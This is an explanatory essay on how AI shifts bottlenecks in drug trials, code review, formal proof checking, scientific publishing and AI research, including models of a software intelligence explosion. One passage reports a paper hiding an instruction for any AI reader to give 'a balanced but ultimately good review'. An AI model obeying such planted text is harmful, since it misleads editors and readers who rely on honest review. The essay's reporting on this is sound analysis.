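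Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher success rate, mainly because too few had completed late-stage trials. The evidence so far neither shows nor rules out a large improvement in Phase II.

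### Where the time and money go

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Insilico's paper on rentosertib, says the company took about 18 months to go from identifying the target to choosing a molecule for development. The usual time is two and a half to four years. Insilico announced its choice in February 2021, and the Phase III trial should run until the end of 2029, so development will have taken almost nine years. At the usual pace of discovery, the whole programme would have taken about 11.4 to 12.9 years instead of 10.4. AI therefore saved between 9% and 19% of the time, and even instant discovery would save only another year and a half.

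Biology accounts for only part of those nine years. Each patient in the Phase III trial takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, because the disease progresses slowly and researchers need that long to see whether lung capacity declines. But the whole trial lasts about 39 months. Researchers will spend most of the other 27 months finding 320 suitable patients at 47 Chinese hospitals, about seven at each, and collecting and checking the data.

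Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists similar delays across biomedical research. Mice need months to breed and sometimes have to grow old before an experiment can begin. Ethics reviews, contracts between universities and permission to use data can each add many months, and recruiting patients can take years. AI shortens few of these steps. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork, but not with negotiating with hundreds of trial sites or enrolling patients, which he thinks account for much of the cost.

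The drug industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, and regulators approve only about 12% of the drugs that enter them. The revenue from each approved drug therefore has to cover trials of about eight candidates. Doubling the success rate would halve that number even if trials got no faster, so predicting more accurately which drugs will fail could be worth more than designing drugs more quickly.

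Several companies now sell such predictions. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, simulates trials on virtual patients and gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results came out. Five of the first six were right, including the failure of a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 11% of the time, so the record is far too short to rely on.

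### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best test of how much development time can shrink when money and attention are plentiful. China released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and within two days Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine. The FDA authorised it for emergency use 340 days after that. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years.

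| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design to first volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| First volunteer to start of Phase III | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Start of Phase III to first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| First result to authorisation | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

The design took only two days because researchers had done the difficult part years before. While studying MERS, a related virus, they had learned to hold the spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna had also been testing vaccines made from messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, so it only had to change the instructions.

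After that, much of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel. Companies normally wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next, and build factories only once they expect to have a product to sell. In 2020 they planned later trials while earlier ones were still running, and made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments took on much of the financial risk. The United States committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna's vaccine that year, including an advance order for 100 million doses. Regulators examined data as it came in instead of waiting for a complete application.

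The biological steps in Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine trial took as long as ever. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers counted cases from two weeks after the second dose, so no volunteer could contribute to the main result in less than six weeks. The FDA also wanted a median of two months' safety data after the last dose. The trial also couldn't produce a result until enough volunteers had caught the virus. The first result was based on 95 cases among about 30,000 volunteers, and 90 of those cases were in the placebo group. If the virus had been spreading at a tenth of the rate, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or far more time.

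Money and organisation can remove years of waiting, but the Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 were an unusually favourable case. The spike protein turned out to be a good target, and a vaccine's effect on infection shows up within months. Even so, Merck abandoned both of its vaccines, and CureVac's, which used messenger RNA like some of the successful ones, was only 48% effective in its main trial. Researchers still have no effective HIV vaccine after four decades, because they don't know how to produce the immune response they need.

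### The RECOVERY trial

Finding treatments for COVID-19 depended even more on how researchers organised their trials. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient nine days after its leaders drafted the protocol. Within three months it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid from the 1950s, saved lives. Of the patients who received it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those who received usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%.

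The trial was fast because it required little work from busy hospitals. Staff at more than 170 of them filled in short forms, a website assigned treatments at random, and the researchers took much of the follow-up data from existing health records. Several drugs shared one comparison group, and the organisers could add or drop a drug without starting a new trial. In the same month, RECOVERY also found that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors around the world were prescribing, didn't reduce deaths.

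The dexamethasone comparison had to be large to detect the drug's effect. It included 6,425 patients, which gave a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points on a difference of 2.8. With a tenth as many patients, the standard error would have been about 3.6 points, larger than the difference itself. COVID-19 researchers had plenty of candidate drugs and willing patients, but they spread the patients across thousands of trials, most of which were too small or poorly designed to show whether the drugs worked. Two FDA officials, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, reviewed the trials in 2021 and found that only about 5% of the treatment groups belonged to randomised trials with enough patients.

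RECOVERY had advantages that most drug trials lack. Its drugs had known safety records, hospitals were full of eligible patients, and the outcome was known after 28 days. A trial of rentosertib has to find people with a rare disease and follow each one for a year. If its 47 hospitals could enrol everyone within three months, treatment would finish after about 15 months, two years before the trial's planned end. A trial shorter than a year would need an earlier measurement that reliably predicts how patients' lungs will fare, which is again a problem of predictive validity.

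## Where did the delay move when AI began to write code, proofs and papers?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had more candidate drugs than well-run trials to test them in. AI has since produced a similar surplus of code, proofs and papers, which people normally check before relying on them.

Checking can cause long delays even when reviewers have enough capacity on average. Suppose they can handle 10 items a week. Items arrive at random, join a single queue and take varying amounts of time to review. The simplest model of such a queue assumes that arrivals are independent of one another and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The average number of weeks an item spends waiting and under review is then

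average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals per week | Average weeks in queue and review | Average items in queue and review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 99 |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a week, a 19% increase, quadruples the delay. Reviewers with nothing to do on a quiet day can't save that time for a busy one, and when they are busy 95% of the time, they clear a backlog very slowly. If every review took exactly the same time, items would wait half as long for their review to begin, but the wait would still rise steeply as arrivals approached 10 a week. Above 10, the queue keeps growing. At 12 arrivals a week, it grows by two items a week, so after a year a new item joins behind about 100 others and waits ten weeks.

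Real queues rarely grow forever, because reviewers start to rush, authors stop submitting or managers let some work skip review.

### Code review at one company

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague usually reviews before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI tools that the company paid for without limit. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025.

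Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same months, and estimated a gain of 1.46 times at the April 2026 level of use. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting the tools at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of pull requests before and 21% after.

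These percentages are shares of a growing total, since the company later handled 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, or 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Careful human review hardly sped up, and the company avoided a growing queue mainly by letting more pull requests skip that review. Even so, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than similar ones by the same developers.

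The company saw no obvious fall in quality. Reviewers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain. Either much of the old reviewing caught few serious mistakes, or skipping it has caused problems that have not yet appeared.

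### Is review the limit, or demand?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the extra code gets towards reaching users. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows output after developers adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

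| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work of reviewing, combining and releasing the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's contribution to each stage and human effort at that stage. If the two had equal weights, this elasticity would limit the gain at any one stage to 26%, however much code AI supplied.

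Part of the decline may come from the units of measurement. AI tools can write more lines than a person would for the same feature, which inflates the first figure. A team that releases monthly may also keep that schedule and put more into each version, which would make the last figure too low.

Demand also seems to limit some software. Demirer and colleagues tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, sharply so in two marketplaces. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. It isn't clear from the data whether these apps are poor or users take time to find them. In either case, their developers would have gained little from faster review. Review is more likely to be the limit inside companies that already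 have a list of features their customers want. The marketplaces also don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, yet it found no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. An 80% share could mean that the total amount of code grew fivefold while staff wrote as much as before, or that the total stayed the same while staff wrote a fifth as much. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of American programmers' Python functions on GitHub and that this raised their output of code by only 3.6%.

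### What a Lean check guarantees

Mathematicians can have a computer check some of their work, which takes little of reviewers' time. They needed this before AI wrote any proofs. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with large computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that the journal's referees could not certify all of it after years of work, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

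Lean, a programming language first developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, lets a computer check mathematical proofs. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bug, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how long it is. Groups of people or AI systems can therefore divide a problem into pieces, solve them separately and combine the results without trusting one another's work.

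Lean can't check that the theorem in the code is the one the author meant to prove. For example, it is famously hard to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But if the code mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number, the proof is trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean will accept it. Readers also have to check that the code doesn't add an axiom that assumes the answer. These checks can take much less time than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that listed its twelve main results and the axioms behind each, so a reader could compare twelve statements with the text instead of working through 249 pages.

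Until recently, translating a proof into Lean was the slow part. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November the company could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A start-up, Axiom Math, translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages. It reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. But when Meta claimed in May to have translated 26 textbooks, its code turned out to be full of mistakes.

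### From ten problems to 722 manuscripts

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, using ten research problems they had already solved. They kept their solutions encrypted until others had tried the problems. OpenAI attempted all ten with an internal model and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". As soon as the organisers released their solutions, experts began to question submissions that had at first looked credible. Scientific American reported that checking the submissions properly would take days, and that judging whether a proof was original would be even harder.

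Eight months later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot. Even if every manuscript counts as a separate result, the whole release took about 2,200 hours, excluding failed attempts. An expert who spent one 40-hour week on each manuscript would need about 28,900 hours, or roughly 15 years.

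Computers had checked only some of the work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%, while Quanta Magazine gives about a third. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing the proof in some cases. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

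At the end of November, Infobae still counted only three withdrawals. That is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because experts have struggled to read some of them. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. That list would help others judge what kinds of problem the model can handle, and so how far to trust an unchecked claim.

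Even a proof with a Lean version may need human checking. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases, as a paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). The code often assumed stricter limits on how quickly certain quantities could change than the paper did, so the Lean check doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably true, but people who read the paper to learn why can't rely on the Lean check.

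### Proof indigestion

Even if every proof were correct, mathematicians could face "proof indigestion", in which results accumulate faster than anyone can understand them. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that the aim of academic mathematics is understanding and that answers alone are worth much less. Without understanding, he writes, people can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just ask for answers and leave the reasons to someone else. The mathematician Terence Tao went further in an October lecture, calling the continued blind pursuit of solutions "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

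In later results, the delay moved to checking by people. OpenAI's models produced a disproof of an important assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems on 16 October, and a proof about the behaviour of waves two days later. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that each had a Lean version by the next day. Three computer scientists then took charge of examining the disproof, and OpenAI promised to pay for a conference about it. A third result, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical basis of particle physics, stayed unpublished while five physicists tried to convince themselves that it was correct.

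Mathematicians had already relied on the classification of finite simple groups for decades although, as Quanta Magazine notes, no one had fully understood the whole proof. Someone who needs a theorem only as a step in another proof can use it safely once Lean has checked it. Short proofs can also be understood quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a new theorem in August, experts traced its key step to papers from 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American, and one of the 2019 authors wrote a summary for his colleagues. The worry that people won't understand AI proofs is strongest for long proofs with new methods, because part of their value is that people could use those methods elsewhere. AI systems might learn to explain such proofs well, or to reuse the methods themselves. If they reuse the methods without explaining them, mathematics could advance without human understanding,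 which Cohn would hardly count as success.

### Papers without a proof checker

Most scientific papers make claims that no program can certify, so readers have relied on rougher signs of quality. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that a polished manuscript used to show that its author had spent months on the work. With AI, good prose takes almost no effort, and one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a reviewing round. Kostakos therefore wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. Tao makes the same point about mathematics in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. Bad mathematicians used to write badly too, which warned readers, but AI-written arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

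The publishing system was under strain before AI could write papers. Journal output rose by 47% between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. AI has since added to the strain, and the clearest sign of its use is citations to papers that don't exist. An audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers found such citations in one in 277 papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, Retraction Watch reports. Only careless authors leave these citations in, so the figure doesn't show how many papers AI helped to write, or how many of them are wrong.

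Ryan Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, expects the bottleneck in quantitative social science to move from producing research to using it. Two things then become scarce. One is adjudication, or deciding which claims to believe, and the other is attention. Briggs divides adjudication into three questions:

- Does the claim make sense?
- Did the researchers test it properly?
- Would the result hold in new data?

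He expects AI to answer most of the first two soon, because they mainly involve information that already exists. The third requires collecting more data, so the number of claims that people cite but nobody has replicated will grow.

Briggs also expects AI to make published findings less reliable at first. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests on data with no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of appearing significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 tests it is over 99%. When each test took weeks, a paper suggested that its author had thought the idea worth the effort. An AI system can run a hundred tests in an afternoon and write up the best one, with a theory to match. Political science already has this problem because its journals strongly prefer significant results. Briggs cites evidence that published significant effects are about three times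 as large as the same effects in repeat studies.

Briggs doesn't think journals should treat the new papers as spam, because he expects many to be good. He would rather separate the jobs that journals now combine. An open store would hold papers, data and code, and different communities would build their own tools to rank them. This is a forecast and a proposal, and he offers no data yet on how much good research goes unread.

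AI systems may still be better at producing papers than at producing good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and the models have improved since. But in these cases the agents' research judgement limited progress more than the time people had to check their work. A reviewer of such a paper would find working code and real experiments, and would have to read closely to discover that they didn't answer the question.

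### Can AI do the checking?

If AI reduces the work of writing, it may also reduce the work of reviewing. Within months, AI tools were reviewing most of the code at the software company. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes pilots of a Google tool at two conferences, STOC and ICML, where 92.1% of participants found its feedback helpful. Among theory authors, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Authors can fix such gaps before a human reviewer sees the paper, which shortens the review queue. These figures are self-reported, however, and an author may like a review that misses the paper's worst mistake.

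In a stricter test, 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). AI reviewers find real problems that people overlook, but someone still has to identify and discard the wrong points, which are nearly one in five.

The AI reviewers also resembled one another. Two of them made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. Three AI reviewers together looked at 83% of the parts that a human panel criticised but made only 46.3% of its specific criticisms. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if they have the same blind spots, in which case the second adds nothing. For the same reason, clinical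 laboratories count several agreeing computer predictions about a gene as one piece of evidence. The study concludes that AI reviewers should join human panels without replacing them.

Authors can also tailor a paper to an automated reviewer. Retraction Watch describes a published paper that contained an instruction for any AI reading it to give "a balanced but ultimately good review", in tiny letters that matched the colour of a graph. The publisher retracted the paper. A better filter can catch hidden text, but it is harder to stop an author from running the same AI reviewer on draft after draft until it approves one. Checking proofs with Lean is safer to automate because its kernel applies fixed rules that persuasive wording can't affect. Even if an AI system makes a thousand attempts at a proof, Lean will reject every one that contains an invalid step.

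For empirical claims, automated checking will probably help most where new data is collected anyway. Briggs's example is claims based on regular surveys, which an AI system could retest whenever a new round comes out. Other claims need a new experiment or new fieldwork, and funders will have to choose which ones to retest. He suggests starting with heavily cited findings that nobody has repeated, or with findings where informed people disagree most about whether a repeat would confirm them.

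## If AI did all the thinking in AI research, would computing power hold it back?

In AI research, testing a claim usually means running another program. An AI system could in principle come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiment and interpret the result. People still do much of this work, but Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which the share of research and development that its AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

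If AI systems did all the thinking in AI research, better AI could do more research and find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI. A software-driven intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by this loop, without any additional chips. But a fixed stock of chips might prevent one, because researchers need experimental compute, the computing power they use to test ideas.

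Thinking would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model writes about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. The chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows for anything from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that all these chips would work on research instead of serving customers.

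### Returns to research effort

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because people find the easy ideas first. The returns to research effort, r, measure how the extra effort balances against the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When research effort doubles, software quality doubles r times. Higher software quality here means that a program needs less computing to reach a given result.

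Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling software quality lets the same chips do twice as much research. If r is 1.4, doubling research effort improves quality 2.6-fold (2^1.4). Research effort then grows 2.6-fold, more than the initial doubling, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, doubling effort improves quality only 1.6-fold, and progress slows.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields by comparing the growth in published papers with the pace of software progress. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

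Chan and colleagues calculate what would follow if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. On the average of the three fields, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. They put the first at 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress, so nine doublings would take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth would take about five weeks.

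The same formula implies infinitely many doublings within 19 months, so it must fail at some point. Chan and colleagues accept this, since r has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Their forecast depends on r staying high while software becomes about 500 times more efficient. It also uses averages that imply doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster, although researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, with r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

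The estimates of r also have problems. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from another, such as residual connections, which language models use but which came from computer vision. Some of the algorithmic gains in the data depended on the rapid growth in computing during those years, which pushes the estimates up. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which pushes them down.

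The largest adjustment is for experimental compute, which the 17-month calculation leaves out. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and thinking (σ) is 1, doubling the thinking alone raises research effort by only 26%, and r has to be divided by three. The estimates of 1.2 and 1.9 then fall to 0.4 and 0.63, so the loop fades. If σ is below 1, research effort is capped, and no value of r would be high enough to sustain the loop. The original estimates apply in full only if σ is above 1.

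### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated their two conflicting values of σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, so the higher σ was, the more computing per employee the companies should have bought. Whitfill and Wu compared computing per employee with relative prices in 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

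They estimated the elasticity σ twice. When they treated computing power as the input, σ was 2.58. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing a company's experimental compute by the compute it used to train that year's models, σ was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

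An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same while the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was. Training runs and experimental compute both grow 1,000-fold, and the number of staff grows 2.6-fold.

| | Input is computing | Input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
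| Quantity per employee | Rises 380-fold | Falls to 38% |
| Implied σ | 2.58 | 0.21 |

A full-size experiment now takes 1,000 times as many calculations at a tenth of the price each, so it costs 100 times as much. Measured in calculations, computing power became cheap and the company rushed to buy more, but measured in full-size experiments, it became extremely expensive and the company hardly cut back, as if it couldn't do without it.

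Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. They point out that if raw computing were the correct input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. But the version with experiments relies more heavily on their weakest data, a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year.

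Cunningham and colleagues cite a later analysis by Josh You, of the research group Epoch AI, which found that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Experimental compute would then have been nine times training compute, a ratio 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. If they were wrong by the same factor in every year, neither elasticity would change, because both depend on how fast experimental compute grew, not on its level. But both would change if the ratio drifted over time. In the example, if the ratio had tripled, the two elasticities would be 3.06 and −0.03, and if it had fallen to a third, they would be 2.10 and 0.45. The two would still disagree in either case.

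The figure of 2.58 is also uncertain because it depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the figure fell to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but only 2.58 is above the threshold that matters for endless acceleration.

An elasticity (σ) slightly below 1 would still allow a large burst of progress. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a value equivalent to a σ of 0.83, at which unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. A reader objected that the ratio of labour to computing had already changed by orders of magnitude, which should have made one of them a hard limit if σ were low, but neither had become one. Davidson found this persuasive and leaned further towards values above 0.83, but thought the objection was weaker if the real input is near-frontier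 experiments.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Suppose a company has enough experimental compute for nine full-size training runs. It could instead run 9,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size. If the small experiments reveal nearly as much, millions of AI systems doing research would have plenty of results to learn from. Developers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and AI systems might learn to make these predictions from even smaller models.

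Better judgement about which experiments to run could also save computing power. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and AI can choose experiments well enough to raise that to one in two, the same chips produce five times as many improvements, and perfect judgement would produce ten times as many. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. That suggests AI judgement is improving, but it doesn't show how many experiments better decisions would save.

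Other ways of getting more experiments look less promising. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they make the final training run more powerful by the same proportion, so a company that keeps training the best model it can will get no more near-frontier experiments from its chips. Cutting back on final training runs wouldn't help much either. If experiments already take 90% of the company's research and development compute, giving them the other 10% would increase their compute by only 11%. AIs doing the research also need chips, which can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months, though it didn't give the starting share.

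Small experiments may also miss the ideas that matter most. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale are the ones that need the most computing to find and validate. This agrees with the evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

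capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Until then, AI researchers could make brilliant discoveries that nobody could use.

The same paper replies that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to keep adding chips. They had little reason to look for ideas that work best with little computing power, although university laboratories do some of this work. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for such ideas. The historical record can't show what they would find, because computing power grew quickly throughout the period it covers.

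### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop instead of choosing a value of σ. They give each link an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another, and multiply the elasticities. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capability by 2%, each 1% increase in capability raises research effort by 0.4%, and each 1% increase in effort eventually improves algorithms by 1%. The product is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so an initial 1% improvement leads to a further 0.8%, then 0.64%, and the effect fades. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last and progress would accelerate without more staff or chips.

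The Epoch Capabilities Index measures a model's capability by combining its results on many tests into one score. Doubling either algorithmic efficiency or computing power adds about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both been tripling every year, which implies that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. The loop in which better AI speeds up AI research would therefore sustain itself if a gain of 4.5 points were enough to double research effort, or about 15% more research productivity per point.

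They estimate the actual figure at 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by 48%, about half the increase the loop needs. Productivity would have had to rise 12-fold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

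The 9% is probably too high as an average, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' own estimate is very likely exaggerated, and because staff are only one input to research. If human work accounts for a third of research effort and σ is 1, quadrupling its productivity raises total effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

But an average over the whole period can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had added nothing to productivity and the last eight had produced all of the fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising. Chan and colleagues take the same calculation as a sign that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

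The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold. At that rate, with the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. If research inputs have recently grown faster than threefold, as OpenAI's rising use of coding tools suggests, the threshold goes back up. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but current estimates can't establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

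### How a growth spurt ends

Even a loop that is strong enough today can weaken as it runs. In a growth spurt of the kind that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI improves only one of two necessary processes that use computing. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, total efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Each term is the computing that one process needs. Suppose each process starts out using half of the total, so A₁ and A₂ are both 2 and A is 1. AI then improves only A₂.

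| Improvement in A₂ | Computing still needed | Total efficiency | Process 2's share of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 times | 0.75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 times | 0.55 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 times | 0.505 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Without limit | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0% |

Total efficiency can at most double, however much the second process improves. The last column is also the control coefficient of A₂. After a tenfold improvement, raising A₂ by another 1% adds only 0.09% to total efficiency, so this link in the loop is less than a fifth as strong as it was at the start. The limit depends on how the developer's computing is initially split between the two processes. If the process that AI can improve used 90% of the computing at the start, total efficiency could rise up to tenfold.

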